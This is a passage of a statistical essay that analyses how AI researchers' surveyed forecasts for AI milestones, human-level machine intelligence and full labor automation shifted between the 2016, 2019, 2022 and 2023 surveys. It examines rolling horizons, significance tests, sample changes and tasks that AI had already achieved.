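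Comparing answers from the same people would be a better test. Among these surveys, only Zhang and colleagues have such data, because they also wrote to everyone who had responded in 2016. Someone who still expected a task to happen on the same date would have given an answer about 3.35 years shorter in 2019. Answers for the tasks instead got longer. The difference, based on 58 matched pairs of forecasts in the fixed-probabilities form, was just significant (p = 0.04). Taken at face value, this means the expected dates moved later by more than the time between the surveys. But these respondents too were now forecasting public achievement instead of feasibility, which would lengthen their answers.

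The HLMI question kept its 2016 wording for this group. The combined forecast of the 49 people who answered both times moved from 2062 to 2076, which was not a statistically significant change. The direction of the change depended on the form of the question. Among the 27 people who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, an earlier forecast. Among the 22 who named probabilities, the median chance of HLMI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%, a later one. The sample is too small to settle whether individual researchers have rolling horizons.

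### Slippage can be rational

Even a perfect rolling horizon need not be a mistake, as a short calculation shows.

A forecaster might think that a task needs a breakthrough, which has the same chance *p* of arriving in any given year. The chance that the task is still out of reach after *n* years is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If the forecaster puts the 50% point five years ahead, then (1 − p)⁵ = 0.5, so *p* is about 13% a year. In 2016, their 50% date would be 2021.

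Now let six years go by without success. This isn't a surprising outcome, as they would have given it a 44% chance. In 2022 they want the probability that the task stays out of reach for another five years, given that it has already done so for six:

(1 − p)¹¹ / (1 − p)⁶ = (1 − p)⁵ = 0.5

They again answer five years, so their date moves from 2021 to 2027. It has moved by the full six years between the surveys, although they used all the information they had and made no error either time.

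The slip can even be longer than six years. Suppose a forecaster thinks a task is equally likely to have a 25% or a 5% chance of being achieved each year. Their 50% point is 5.1 years ahead. After six years without success, which is much more likely at the lower rate, they put about 80% on that rate, and their 50% point is almost ten years ahead. This may explain the Go task, which slipped by 7.5 years and which Alexander counts as unmet in 2022. It can't explain poker, which slipped by eight years, because AI had already beaten top professionals in 2019.

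Other researchers presumably expect steady progress, with the chance of success starting low and rising each year. Their dates should move later by a smaller amount. The next table shows how much later the dates should move after six years with no success and no other news, based on the gamma curves that the survey team fitted to the answers.

| 50% point in 2016 | Same chance every year (shape 1) | Chance rises slowly (shape 2) | Chance rises steeply (shape 4) |
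|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years ahead | 6.0 years | 3.9 years | 2.8 years |
| 10 years ahead | 6.0 years | 2.8 years | 1.2 years |
| 30 years ahead | 6.0 years | 1.3 years | 0.1 years |

Unless the chance is constant, near dates should slip more than distant ones. Someone who expected success in about five years has learned a lot from six years without it, but someone who expected it in 30 years has learned almost nothing. The actual revisions follow this order. The tasks less than ten years away slipped by about five years, which is between the first two columns. For the tasks exactly ten years away, the median slip of one year is close to the 1.2 years for a steeply rising chance, and the mean of 2.3 years is closer to the figure for a slowly rising one. So sensible forecasters who had seen no relevant news could have produced a median slip of about three years out of six, and the figure need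 not be a compromise between good forecasting and Platt's law.

For the history essay, the 2016 answers fit a curve of shape 2 with a 50% point 7 years ahead, in 2023. After six years without success, the same curve puts the 50% point 4.4 years after 2022, in 2026. The median respondent in 2022 said 2025, so the forecast moved later by slightly less than the passage of time alone would justify.

The HLMI forecasts, which come from several hundred people, allow a similar check. In 2016 the aggregate forecast gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and a 50% chance by 2061. On a gamma curve through those two points, six years without HLMI should move the 10% date to about 2029 and the 50% date to about 2065. In 2022 the dates were 2029 and 2060. The 10% date moved almost exactly as far as expected from the passage of time alone, while the 50% date was about five years earlier than expected.

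No version of this calculation can make a date move earlier, so the drops of 14 to 29 years for the bestseller, Putnam and theorem tasks need another explanation, such as a response to progress in AI or a difference between the two samples.

The constant-chance argument also has a weakness for the near tasks. A forecast can stay at five years after six years without news, but there was plenty of news between 2016 and 2022. If the advances of those years had persuaded someone that the yearly chance had risen from 13% to 20%, their 50% point would have been 3.1 years away, in 2025. A constant-chance forecaster who answers "five years" again implies that success in the coming year was no more likely in 2022 than in 2016. That might be reasonable for folding laundry, but it is harder to defend for answering simple factual questions, where the median went from 5 years to 4.5 even though GPT-3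 had come out in between.

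## From 2022 to 2023: which dates moved after ChatGPT

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the forecast date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, according to Grace and colleagues. The dates moved one year earlier on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) changed far more, moving 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively.

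The surveys were about fifteen months apart, not the one year that Grace and colleagues assume, so the forecast date for the average task moved only about nine months earlier.

One task, writing bestselling fiction, accounts for a fair share of even that change. In a summary of the results, AI Impacts says that its forecast "dropped by more than half to ~2030". That date was about seven years away in 2023, so the forecast in 2022 must have been more than 14 years away, and the date moved earlier by roughly six years or more. The dates for the other 31 tasks moved earlier by about seven months on average.

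### The revisions task by task

Grace and colleagues show most of the dates as dots on a chart that ranks the tasks by how much earlier their dates moved between the two surveys. The ranking uses the averaged curves, so it covers both forms of the question.

The best published figures for the size of each change come from an appendix to the same paper, which covers only the people who named years. It compares their 2022 and 2023 answers for a 50% chance using *trimmed means*, averages that leave out the highest and lowest answers. Subtracting the fifteen months between the surveys from the drop in the expected wait gives how much earlier the date became. For laundry, the wait fell by only 0.67 years in those 1.25 years, so the date moved about 0.6 years later.

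Some of the 2023 dates in the last column are inferred from another chart, which ranks all the milestones by their 2023 date. The text states a few of those dates, which set limits on the rest. For example, fine-tuning a language model had a date of 2028 or earlier, so the 16 older tasks that rank ahead of it did too. The January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues gives the dates for the two most distant of the 32 tasks.

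In the table below, a minus sign means the date moved earlier. The 2016 to 2022 changes come from Alexander. The tasks are in the same order as in the first chart, with the largest shift to an earlier date at the top, except for publishable theorems, which the chart shows on a separate scale.

| Task | Change 2016 to 2022 (years) | Change 2022 to 2023 (years) | 50% year in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
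| Write a bestseller | −14 | −4.8 | about 2030 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | −4 | −1.3 | 2030–2033 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | −24 | −1.7 | 2030–2033 |
| Write simple Python code | −1 | −1.3 | by 2028 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | +6 | −3.8 | by 2028 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | +1 | −1.0 | by 2028 |
| Explain a machine's game moves | +5 | −0.5 | 2030–2033 |
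| Win a 5 km race on two legs | +6 | −2.3 | 2030–2033 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | +3 | −1.4 | by 2030 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | +4 | −1.4 | by 2028 |
| Transcribe speech in noise | +1 | −1.5 | by 2028 |
| Answer simple factual questions | +5.5 | −0.4 | by 2028 |
| Beat the best Go players with limited training | +7.5 | −0.3 | 2030–2033 |
| Find the equations of a virtual world | +1 | +4.8 | 2035 |
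| Recognize an object after one picture | +3 | +0.1 | by 2030 |
| Fake an artist's song | +1 | −1.1 | by 2028 |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | +2 | −1.5 | by 2028 |
| Handle telephone banking | +5 | 0.0 | by 2028 |
| Read aloud like a voice actor | +1 | −0.7 | by 2028 |
| Play an unfamiliar game like a novice | +6 | −1.2 | by 2030 |
| Re-create a scene from a new angle | +1 | −0.7 | by 2030 |
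| Group images of unfamiliar objects | +4.5 | +1.0 | by 2028 |
| Write a high-school history essay | +2 | 0.0 | by 2028 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | +8 | +0.2 | by 2028 |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | +6 | −0.4 | by 2028 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | +4 | +1.0 | by 2028 |
| Learn to sort long lists | +6 | +0.4 | by 2030 |
| Beat testers at all Atari games | +1 | +1.7 | by 2030 |
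| Fold laundry | +5.5 | +0.6 | by 2030 |
| Assemble LEGO | +1 | +1.7 | 2030–2033 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | +5 | +1.7 | by 2028 |
| Prove publishable theorems | −29 | +1.3 | 2045 |

The two measures broadly agree. Among people who named years, 19 dates moved earlier and 13 later, compared with 21 and 11 for the averaged curves. Four of the 13 that moved later (phone banking, the history essay, poker and recognizing an object from one picture) did so by less than three months, so they would count as earlier if the surveys had been exactly a year apart. Dates from people who named years moved about five months earlier on average, a smaller change than in the averaged curves. Either the other half of the sample revised more, or part of the change came from the extreme answers that trimming removes.

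The forecast for writing a bestseller moved most by either measure. The chart shows the next-largest changes for translating a newly discovered language, the Putnam competition and writing Python code, but respondents who named years revised each of these forecasts by less than two years. Their second-largest revision was for answering unsettled questions, such as what causes the demographic transition.

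The 11 tasks that moved later must include the ten lowest in the chart's ranking. These run from grouping images down to StarCraft and include LEGO, laundry, both Atari tasks, poker, Angry Birds, sorting and the history essay. The eleventh is either re-creating a scene from a new angle or publishable theorems. The ranking doesn't show which, because the theorem task is on its own scale.

The forecast date for the essay-writing task probably moved very little. This is surprising, because the 2023 survey came ten months after the release of ChatGPT, which can write essays. Respondents who named years shortened their expected wait by 1.24 years, almost exactly the time between the two surveys. The task also had the second-earliest date of all 39 tasks in 2023, after the Python task, so its date had little room to move earlier.

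For the equations of a virtual world, the two measures moved in opposite directions. People who named years gave a wait 3.5 years longer than in 2022, but on the chart the task ranks above every task that moved later, so its averaged curve must have moved earlier. Presumably the people who named probabilities had become much more optimistic. This revision is therefore poor evidence of what researchers in general thought by 2023.

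### Most of the earlier slip remained

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the forecast dates for 27 tasks moved later, by 3.8 years on average. Over the next fifteen months, the dates for those tasks moved earlier by about two months on average. Fifteen of the 27 dates moved earlier, and the other 12 stayed the same or moved later still.

Only three of the 27 tasks returned to their 2016 dates: transcribing speech, answering open-ended questions and faking an artist's song. Each of those dates had slipped by one year. The dates for answering questions with no settled answer and for the 5 km race had both slipped by six years; the first then moved almost four years earlier and the second a little over two. Poker's date had slipped the furthest and did not move any earlier.

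These comparisons are rough because the first column of changes uses medians and the second uses trimmed means. But the conclusion would hold even if the forecast for each of the 27 tasks had moved earlier by a full year, since that would have reversed only about a quarter of the average slip.

The averaged curves also allow a direct comparison of 2016 with 2023 for a few tasks:

| Task | 50% year in 2016 | 50% year in 2023 |
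|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | between late 2023 and 2028 |
| Fold laundry | 2022 | between late 2023 and 2030 |
| Beat the best Go players with limited training | 2034 | 2030–2033 |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | about 2030 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2060 | 2045 |

The 2023 dates for poker and laundry had to be later than the 2016 forecasts, which had already passed by the time of the third survey. The date for Go was roughly back to its 2016 forecast. The dates for the bestseller, Putnam, Python and the newly discovered language moved earlier in both periods, so the 2023 revisions for these four tasks continued an existing trend.

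The forecast date for the theorem task also moved much earlier between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, but apparently not after ChatGPT. Respondents who named years gave almost exactly the same wait in 2023 as in 2022.

### Occupations

The date for AI researchers moved by far the most of the four occupations, by 25 years according to AI Impacts. Among people who named years, the wait fell by 22 years for AI researchers, 5.9 for surgeons and 3.5 for retail salespeople, so all three dates moved earlier.

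Grace and colleagues write that all four occupations had earlier dates in 2023 than in 2022, but this is probably a mistake for truck drivers, whose date probably moved later by a year or so. Their chart ranks truck driver between LEGO and laundry, which both moved later, and people who named years gave a slightly longer wait than in 2022.

In the 2023 survey, the forecast date for truck driving was about 2035, judging by its rank between two tasks that were each forecast to be 12 years away. That is eight years later than the date forecast in 2016.

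Respondents also named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated, and the forecast time until its automation fell by about 32 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Part of the drop could come from a change in which occupations people named, since they were free to choose any. In 2023 the most common choices were computing and mathematical jobs (91 answers), the sciences (77) and healthcare practitioners (56).

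### Human-level AI

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The HLMI date barely moved in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in fifteen months. That shift is far too large to be explained by a change in the calculation. AI Impacts originally reported the 2022 date as 2059, and Grace and colleagues say that small changes to their code and data cleaning moved it by one year, to 2060.

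The 10% dates moved later between 2016 and 2022, then earlier in 2023, but remained slightly later than in 2016. So compared with 2016, respondents in 2023 thought human-level AI was a little less likely in the very near term and considerably more likely by the middle of the century. For HLMI, the gap between the 10% and 50% dates shrank from 36 years in 2016 to 20 in 2023.

Grace and colleagues also compare the two forms of the question. In 2023, the forecast from people who named probabilities put HLMI 34 years away, still less than the 37 years for everyone combined in 2022. They take this as evidence of a substantial shift, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because the time between the surveys accounts for 1.25 of the three years' difference. A better comparison uses the same form in both years. Among people who named years, the wait fell by 12.5 years, close to the change in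 the combined forecast.

The much larger 48-year change in the FAOL date could reflect only a small change in opinion, because the FAOL curve is so flat that a small change can move its 50% date by decades. Using the survey team's method on the 2023 answers, Adamczewski gets a 20% chance by 2051, 50% by 2110 and 80% by 2843. The FAOL curve therefore takes 59 years to rise from 20% to 50%, compared with 16 years for the HLMI curve. The paper's 50% date for FAOL is 2116, six years later than Adamczewski's, even though the method was the same.

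Adamczewski also found that respondents' probabilities for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and one near 100%. A few more optimists in the 2023 sample could therefore have moved the 50% date a long way.

The 2023 HLMI date is also odd, because HLMI requires machines to do every task and so should arrive no sooner than the hardest one on the list. The 2022 date was easily late enough to meet this condition. The 2023 date was 2047, only two years after the forecast for publishable theorems and three years before the forecast for solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics. It was also earlier than the dates for replacing surgeons and AI researchers.

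Different people answered these questions, so individual respondents may not have been inconsistent. But the 13-year revision seems to reflect a change in their general impression of how fast AI was moving, rather than an adding up of new forecasts for the hardest tasks, since the theorem date hardly changed.

### Absolute and proportional change

The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for the average task moved one year earlier, partly because near dates have less room to move. Most of the difference disappears when each revision is measured as a share of the original wait, so the gap in years is not good evidence that researchers changed their minds only about distant goals.

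The forecast wait for HLMI fell 37%, from 38 years to 24, and the wait for FAOL fell 35%, from 142 years to 93. The next table compares these falls with those for the tasks, grouped by Alexander's 2022 medians. The task figures again come from people who named years. The last column shows how much the wait would have fallen if the forecast date had stayed the same.

| How far ahead in 2022 | Average wait in 2022 (years) | Fall in the wait (years) | Fall as a share of the wait | Fall if the date had not moved |
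|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 5 years (6 tasks) | 3.1 | 0.9 | 29% | 41% |
| Exactly 5 years (16 tasks) | 5.0 | 1.2 | 24% | 25% |
| 6 to 15 years (10 tasks) | 9.7 | 2.8 | 29% | 13% |
| HLMI | 38 | 14 | 37% | 3% |
| FAOL | 142 | 49 | 35% | 1% |

The expected wait fell by about a quarter to a third, whether the milestone was near or distant. The middle group's figure would be 30% without the odd result for the task about the equations of a virtual world. The percentages for tasks are probably a little too high, because they divide a change in trimmed means by a median, and a few forecasts of long waits tend to pull trimmed means above the median. Even so, the revisions for tasks were small mainly because the expected waits were short.

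As the last column shows, the dates for the six nearest tasks moved later, because their fall of 29% is less than the passage of time alone would have produced. The dates for the 16 tasks in the middle group barely moved. The passage of time accounts for less than half of the fall for the ten more distant tasks, and for almost none of it for HLMI.

We can also measure each revision as a share of the time remaining until the forecast date. If the dates for the ten distant tasks had not moved, they would have been 8.5 years away in October 2023. They were instead 6.9 years away, which is 18% less. The same calculation gives a reduction of about 35% for HLMI, 34% for FAOL and no reduction for the middle group. By this measure, the near tasks did change less.

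The better comparison depends on how a forecaster expects AI to achieve a task. If they think AI has the same chance of achieving it each year, the passage of time alone doesn't shorten the expected wait, so any shorter wait means they now think the yearly chance is higher.

For the middle group, a fall from 5 years to 3.8 means the yearly chance rose from 13% to 17%. It rose from about 7% to 10% for the more distant tasks, and from 1.8% to 2.8% for HLMI. These are relative increases of roughly 30%, 40% and 60%, so on this view researchers became noticeably more optimistic about near tasks too, even where the date didn't move.

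If the forecaster instead expected steady progress toward a particular date, only a change in that date shows that they changed their mind. On this view, the year of ChatGPT and GPT-4 barely affected the typical forecast for tasks five years away or less, but clearly affected the forecasts for more distant tasks.

The forecast wait for an AI-written bestseller fell by more than half, a larger proportional change than for HLMI or FAOL. Very little of that drop came from the year that passed between the surveys.

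## Separating real changes from noise and a changed sample

Researchers surveyed in 2023 clearly expected shorter waits for the tasks as a group than those surveyed in 2022. For most individual tasks, though, the change is too small to distinguish from chance differences in who responded. Writing a bestseller is the only task whose date moved earlier by clearly more than the sampling error, and even that change is not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tasks.

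### Yuen's test

Grace and colleagues tested each change between 2022 and 2023 among respondents in the fixed-probabilities framing, who estimated how many years it would take for AI to have a 50% chance of being able to do a task. Ordinary means would be uninformative because a few very large answers would dominate them.

Yuen's test, which the statistician Karen Yuen proposed in 1974, compares trimmed means instead. The usual version drops the highest 20% and the lowest 20% of the answers in each group, although Grace and colleagues do not give the share they dropped. The test statistic is

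T = (M₂₀₂₂ − M₂₀₂₃) / √(d₂₀₂₂ + d₂₀₂₃)

where M is a group's trimmed mean and d is the squared standard error of that mean. For a group of n answers, of which h remain after trimming,

d = (n − 1)s² / (h(h − 1))

Here s² is the variance of all n answers after replacing each dropped answer with the nearest one kept. A large T means the gap between the two surveys is large compared with the scatter of the answers.

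Grace and colleagues used a bootstrap version, which doesn't assume that the answers follow a bell curve. It shifts the two groups so that their trimmed means are equal, repeatedly draws random samples from each, and calculates T for each pair of samples. The p-value is the share of these Ts that are at least as far from zero as the real one. All the p-values in their full table of results are multiples of 0.0002, which suggests 5,000 draws.

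### Seven significant results out of 32

Seven of the 32 tasks have p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05, and the expected wait fell for all seven. The table lists these seven and three other tasks discussed below. A minus sign in the last column means an earlier date.

| Task | Fall in the wait (years) | 95% interval for the fall | p-value | 95% interval for the change in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
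| Write a bestseller | 6.06 | 2.42 to 9.70 | .0038 | −8.5 to −1.2 |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2.70 | 0.77 to 4.63 | .0072 | −3.4 to +0.5 |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 2.74 | 1.06 to 4.41 | .0116 | −3.2 to +0.2 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 5.00 | 1.11 to 8.90 | .0258 | −7.7 to +0.1 |
| Win a 5 km race on two legs | 3.54 | 0.29 to 6.80 | .0362 | −5.6 to +1.0 |
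| Re-create a scene from a new angle | 1.90 | 0.15 to 3.65 | .0366 | −2.4 to +1.1 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2.25 | 0.19 to 4.32 | .0398 | −3.1 to +1.1 |
| Find the equations of a virtual world | −3.53 | −7.19 to 0.12 | .0578 | +1.1 to +8.4 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | −0.45 | −1.81 to 0.92 | .5176 | +0.3 to +3.1 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 0.22 | −0.64 to 1.08 | .5688 | +0.2 to +1.9 |

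If nobody's expectations had changed, an average of 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 tasks would still have p-values below 0.05 by chance. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05 / 32 = 0.0016. No task meets this threshold, since the lowest p-value is 0.0038.

A more lenient method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false positives among the results we accept. No task passes at the 5% level under this method either. We would have to tolerate an expected share of about 12% to accept the top three results, and about 18% to accept all seven.

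This doesn't mean that nothing changed. The Bonferroni correction guards against false positives when we claim that the forecast for a particular task changed. For the tasks as a group, it makes more sense to ask how often chance would produce seven or more low p-values out of 32. If the tests were independent, this would happen about 1 time in 1,100. They are not quite independent, because each respondent answered questions about several tasks and one unusual optimist can affect several results, but that is unlikely to explain a result this extreme.

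The forecast for a task may have changed even if the p-value is high. The typical 95% interval extends 2.9 years on either side of the estimate, but the average revision was about a year, so the test had little chance of detecting a revision of that size. For the Putnam competition, the interval for the change in the forecast wait runs from five years longer to eleven years shorter.

By contrast, the result for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) remains significant after any reasonable correction for multiple comparisons. The expected wait fell by 12.5 years, with an interval from 7.6 to 17.4 and a p-value of .0001 or less. Of the 39 results in the full table, which also covers occupations and full automation of labor, only this one passes the Bonferroni threshold.

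### A shorter wait is not always an earlier date

The test compares predicted waits rather than calendar dates. Grace and colleagues describe the HLMI result as a difference in "predicted time until a 50% chance", and they converted any calendar year that a respondent typed into a number of years. So if researchers had predicted the same dates again, their waits would still have fallen by the fifteen months between the surveys. With enough respondents, that fall would also be statistically significant.

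To test whether a date moved, we check whether the interval for the fall excludes 1.25 years. Only the bestseller's interval excludes it in the direction of an earlier date. That date moved between about 1 and 8.5 years earlier, and the p-value for the change would be roughly 0.01. The other six significant results are compatible with no change in the date.

Three intervals exclude 1.25 years in the other direction, so the forecast dates for the virtual-world equations, StarCraft and Angry Birds moved later. Respondents in 2022 already thought StarCraft and Angry Birds were only two or three years away, and respondents in 2023 may have again predicted a similar number of years. For the equations task, the averaged curve moved the opposite way.

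Four of the 32 dates changed significantly, compared with the 1.6 we would expect by chance. Four or more would change by chance about 7% of the time. The count also depends on the length of the gap between the surveys. If they had been exactly one year apart, the dates for transcription and questions with no settled answer would also be significantly earlier, like the date for the bestseller, and the change for Angry Birds would no longer be significant.

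The bestseller result is still more believable than its p-value alone would suggest, because the averaged curves show a shift of similar size and the forecast date had already become much earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. None of the three tasks whose forecast dates became later has similar support from both measures and both periods.

If a forecaster thinks AI has the same chance of success every year, zero change is the right comparison, and the original p-values do test for a change of mind. The seven results are therefore decent evidence that researchers had become more optimistic about some tasks, but poor evidence that they had revised the particular dates they expected.

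### How uncertain the average is

Grace and colleagues report an average shift of one year with a standard error of 0.18, which does not fit their standard deviation of 2.0. The standard error of an average over 32 tasks should be 2.0 / √32 = 0.35, about twice the published figure. They do not explain how they calculated their figure, and it may be hard to trace because, according to Adamczewski, anyone repeating the earlier analyses had to run pieces of code by hand in an undocumented order.

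The 95% interval for the average shift is about 0.6 to 1.4 years with a standard error of 0.18 years, and about 0.3 to 1.7 years with a standard error of 0.35. Allowing for the three extra months between the surveys moves the wider interval to between almost zero and about 1.5 years. Without the bestseller task, the average shift is about seven months with a standard error of about four months, so the interval includes zero.

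That calculation treats the 32 tasks as a sample of all the tasks the survey might have included. The average would also vary with a different set of respondents. To estimate that variation in the fixed-probabilities framing, we can divide each task's difference by its T to get the standard error for that task. Combining these gives an average fall in the wait of 1.64 years, with a standard error of about 0.28. This again assumes that the tasks are independent, so the true standard error is probably somewhat higher. The fall is nearly six standard errors from zero, so it is very unlikely to be luck. After subtracting 1.25 years, however, the interval for the average change in date runs from two months later to eleven months earlier.

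The size of the fall in the wait varied across tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.7 years. Based on the same standard errors, sampling error alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 1.6 years if the true fall had been identical for every task. A test of whether the falls were identical gives a p-value of roughly 0.02, so some of the differences between tasks are probably real. But most of the spread is noise, so a task's exact rank by size of fall means little.

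The ranking by averaged curves should be more reliable, since it draws on about twice as many people. Grace and colleagues published no error margins for those dates, so it is hard to know by how much.

### The noisier 2016 baseline

Forecasts changed more between 2016 and 2022, but the samples were smaller and no comparable tests exist for those changes. Zhang and colleagues published the spread of the 2016 answers for many of the tasks, which allows a rough check.

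In 2016, about three quarters of the 16 people who gave a number of years for publishable theorems answered 20 or more. The median answer in 2022 was 15. For the Putnam competition, about three quarters of 18 people answered at least 11 years in 2016, and the median in 2022 was 5. Even with so few respondents, shifts this large are hard to attribute to chance.

Many of the smaller changes could easily be noise. In 2016, the middle half of the 14 answers for folding laundry ran from 3 to about 9 years, so the median has a margin of error of roughly three years. For several other near-term tasks, the margin is about two years. A five-year slip is larger than either margin, and the overall pattern is convincing because so many near-term tasks slipped together. But for tasks that slipped by a single year, we cannot tell whether the date really moved.

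### Changes in the sample and the cleaning

The comparison so far assumes that both surveys sampled the same kind of researcher. The biggest known difference between the samples is the four venues that the team added in 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the 2023 forecasts of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those of people who had not. The two groups' dates differ by less than 0.6 years for 30 of the 32 tasks. The exceptions are beating professional testers at all Atari games (4.5 years) and telephone banking (1.3 years).

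People from outside the two original conferences made up 42% of those who opened the survey. The 4.5-year gap between the two groups' Atari forecasts could therefore move the combined date by almost two years, about as much as it moved between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues do not state which group gave the later date, so adding the new venues might explain the whole revision or might have hidden a larger one. For HLMI, the gap between the groups was only 0.25 years, which is negligible compared with the 13-year revision.

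The other differences look almost too small. For publishable theorems, a task forecast to be about 22 years away, the gap is 0.07 years (less than a month). Randomly splitting some 250 answers into two groups should usually produce a bigger gap. Grace and colleagues give no method for the comparison, so it is only mildly reassuring. Comparing the 2022 respondents directly with the NeurIPS and ICML authors from 2023 would be a cleaner check.

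Where respondents come from also affects their answers. In 2023, those who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. If their share of the sample had risen by 20 percentage points, the forecast HLMI date would have moved about two years earlier. Even a rise from 0% to 100% of the sample would not explain the full 13-year shift.

The effect of the $50 payment is harder to assess. AI Impacts mentions no payment in its account of the 2022 survey. In 2023 the team eventually offered the money to everyone, including the initially unpaid pilot group, and Grace and colleagues report no comparison of paid and unpaid forecasts. From 2022 to 2023, the share of respondents who finished the survey rose from 73% to 95%, and the share of timing answers that the team discarded because the probabilities fell over time rose from 1.8% to 3.1%. Payment may have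 kept people who would otherwise have quit, including some who answered carelessly. There is no obvious reason why such people would give earlier dates, but nobody has tested whether they did.

Differences in the handling of "never" answers and in question wording are probably minor. In one part of their appendix, Grace and colleagues write that in 2022 they replaced "never" with the highest number anyone else had given, but in 2023 they replaced it with 100 million years. (Another part gives 100 million without distinguishing the surveys.) Trimming removes these answers as long as they are rare, and the averaged curves barely depend on the exact number. The 32 task questions were identical in 2022 and 2023, so edits to the descriptions could only have affected comparisons with 2016. The team also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, and the effect of that change is unknown.

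### Asking the same people twice

The best protection against a changed sample is to survey the same people again, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2019. Of the 352 people they contacted, 84 replied, and they could match 49 of these to usable HLMI answers and 41 to usable task answers. The respondents were not fully representative, since 14% had studied in Asia as undergraduates, compared with 29% of non-respondents.

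These respondents predicted longer waits for the tasks in 2019 than in 2016, with a p-value of 0.04. This is weak evidence of a real change. The team ran three tests of this kind, two of them on HLMI, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction. Every task had fewer than ten matched pairs, and a separate test of all the task forecasts together found no significant change.

Among new respondents in 2019 who named years, the median wait was shorter than in 2016 for 11 of the 18 shared tasks, longer for six and the same for one. Returning respondents' waits grew instead. Both groups were forecasting public achievement rather than feasibility, so that change of wording can't explain the difference between them. The groups answered about different mixes of tasks, and the numbers are small. Still, we would expect this pattern if the field's average became more optimistic because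 new people joined, while the researchers already in it did not become more optimistic.

Newcomers probably do not explain the changes between 2022 and 2023. The two surveys invited researchers who had published only a year apart, which left little time for turnover. Grace and colleagues also found that time in the field had no significant effect on HLMI forecasts in 2023, although that comparison included only about 200 people.

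Better data may exist, because in 2022 AI Impacts wrote to everyone who had completed the 2016 or 2019 survey and gave them the same questions as before, to build what it called a "matched panel". Neither its account of the 2022 survey nor the journal paper includes any results from the panel. Because the 2016 and 2022 questions were almost identical, those answers could show whether the later dates came from the same people repeating "five years" or from new people saying it for the first time.

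## Forecasts for tasks AI could already do

In 2022, researchers forecast future dates for several tasks that AI had arguably already done. The clearest case is poker, where the program Pluribus beat top professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, in 2019. Three years later, the median respondent thought AI was five years from playing well enough to win that event. Alexander also counts grouping images of unfamiliar objects and writing simple Python code as done in 2021, but the 2022 respondents expected both to take three more years.

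These dates are medians, so at least half of the people who gave a number of years for poker said five or more.

The poker milestone only requires the task to be feasible, and a leading lab could probably have adapted Pluribus to tournaments within a year. Pluribus itself arguably did not meet the milestone, because it played at six-player tables where everyone started each hand with the same number of chips, whereas the main World Series event is a tournament with thousands of entrants and very unequal stacks.

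### The ChatGPT control group

Respondents may have found it so odd to be asked about a task AI could already do that they assumed they had misunderstood the question. To check this, Alexander looked at tasks that AI first did soon after the survey. His judges decided that ChatGPT, which OpenAI released about four months after the survey closed, could do five of them. Respondents had predicted that these five were roughly four to ten years away.

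Alexander doesn't name the five tasks, but the numbers of years he gives match those for the five tasks dated 2022 in his table of the 2022 forecasts. These are sorting long lists (5 years), answering simple factual questions (4.5 years), answering open-ended questions (5 years), answering questions with no settled answer (10 years), and explaining a machine's game moves (9 years).

In his view, the correct answer was about three months. By the survey's definition it was zero, since a lab that releases a system in November could clearly have built it within a year of the previous summer. But hardly anyone outside OpenAI could have known this, so failing to foresee ChatGPT is more forgivable than overlooking Pluribus. Other researchers had to judge from GPT-3 and PaLM, a larger language model that Google had described in April 2022.

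The control group shows that respondents' forecasts could be years too late even when the question contained no trick. The comparison can't rule out an effect from the trick, because the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty. On average, forecasts put the three finished tasks 3.7 years ahead and the five ChatGPT tasks 6.7 years ahead.

Alexander counts these eight tasks and the history essay as done by 2023. Respondents to the 2022 survey expected those nine to take 5.3 years on average and the other 23 to take 6.4, so they had little idea which tasks AI would do first. He puts the correlation at between 0.1 and 0.2.

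He also points out that eight of the nine happened earlier than the dates to which respondents gave a 10% chance. This sounds worse than it is, because when AI had done a task before the survey or would do it within four months, respondents could avoid that error only by answering zero or a fraction of a year.

### Disputed verdicts

Alexander used three judges, whom he doesn't name, and calls dating each task "hard and subjective". All three agreed on poker, but he doesn't report how many agreed on each of the other tasks. Levermore (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, made his own list and judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones by February 2023. His 90% interval was 7 to 15.

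| Task | Year AI did it, per Alexander | Met by February 2023, per Levermore | Years ahead in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | Yes | 5 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2021 | Yes | 3 |
| Write simple Python code | 2021 | Yes | 3 |
| Re-create a scene from a new angle | 2021 or not yet | Yes | 5 |
| Transcribe speech in noise | 2022 or not yet | Yes | 5 |
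| Learn to sort long lists | 2022 | Yes | 5 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | Yes | 4.5 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | Yes | 5 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2022 | Yes | 10 |
| Explain a machine's game moves | 2022 | Yes | 9 |
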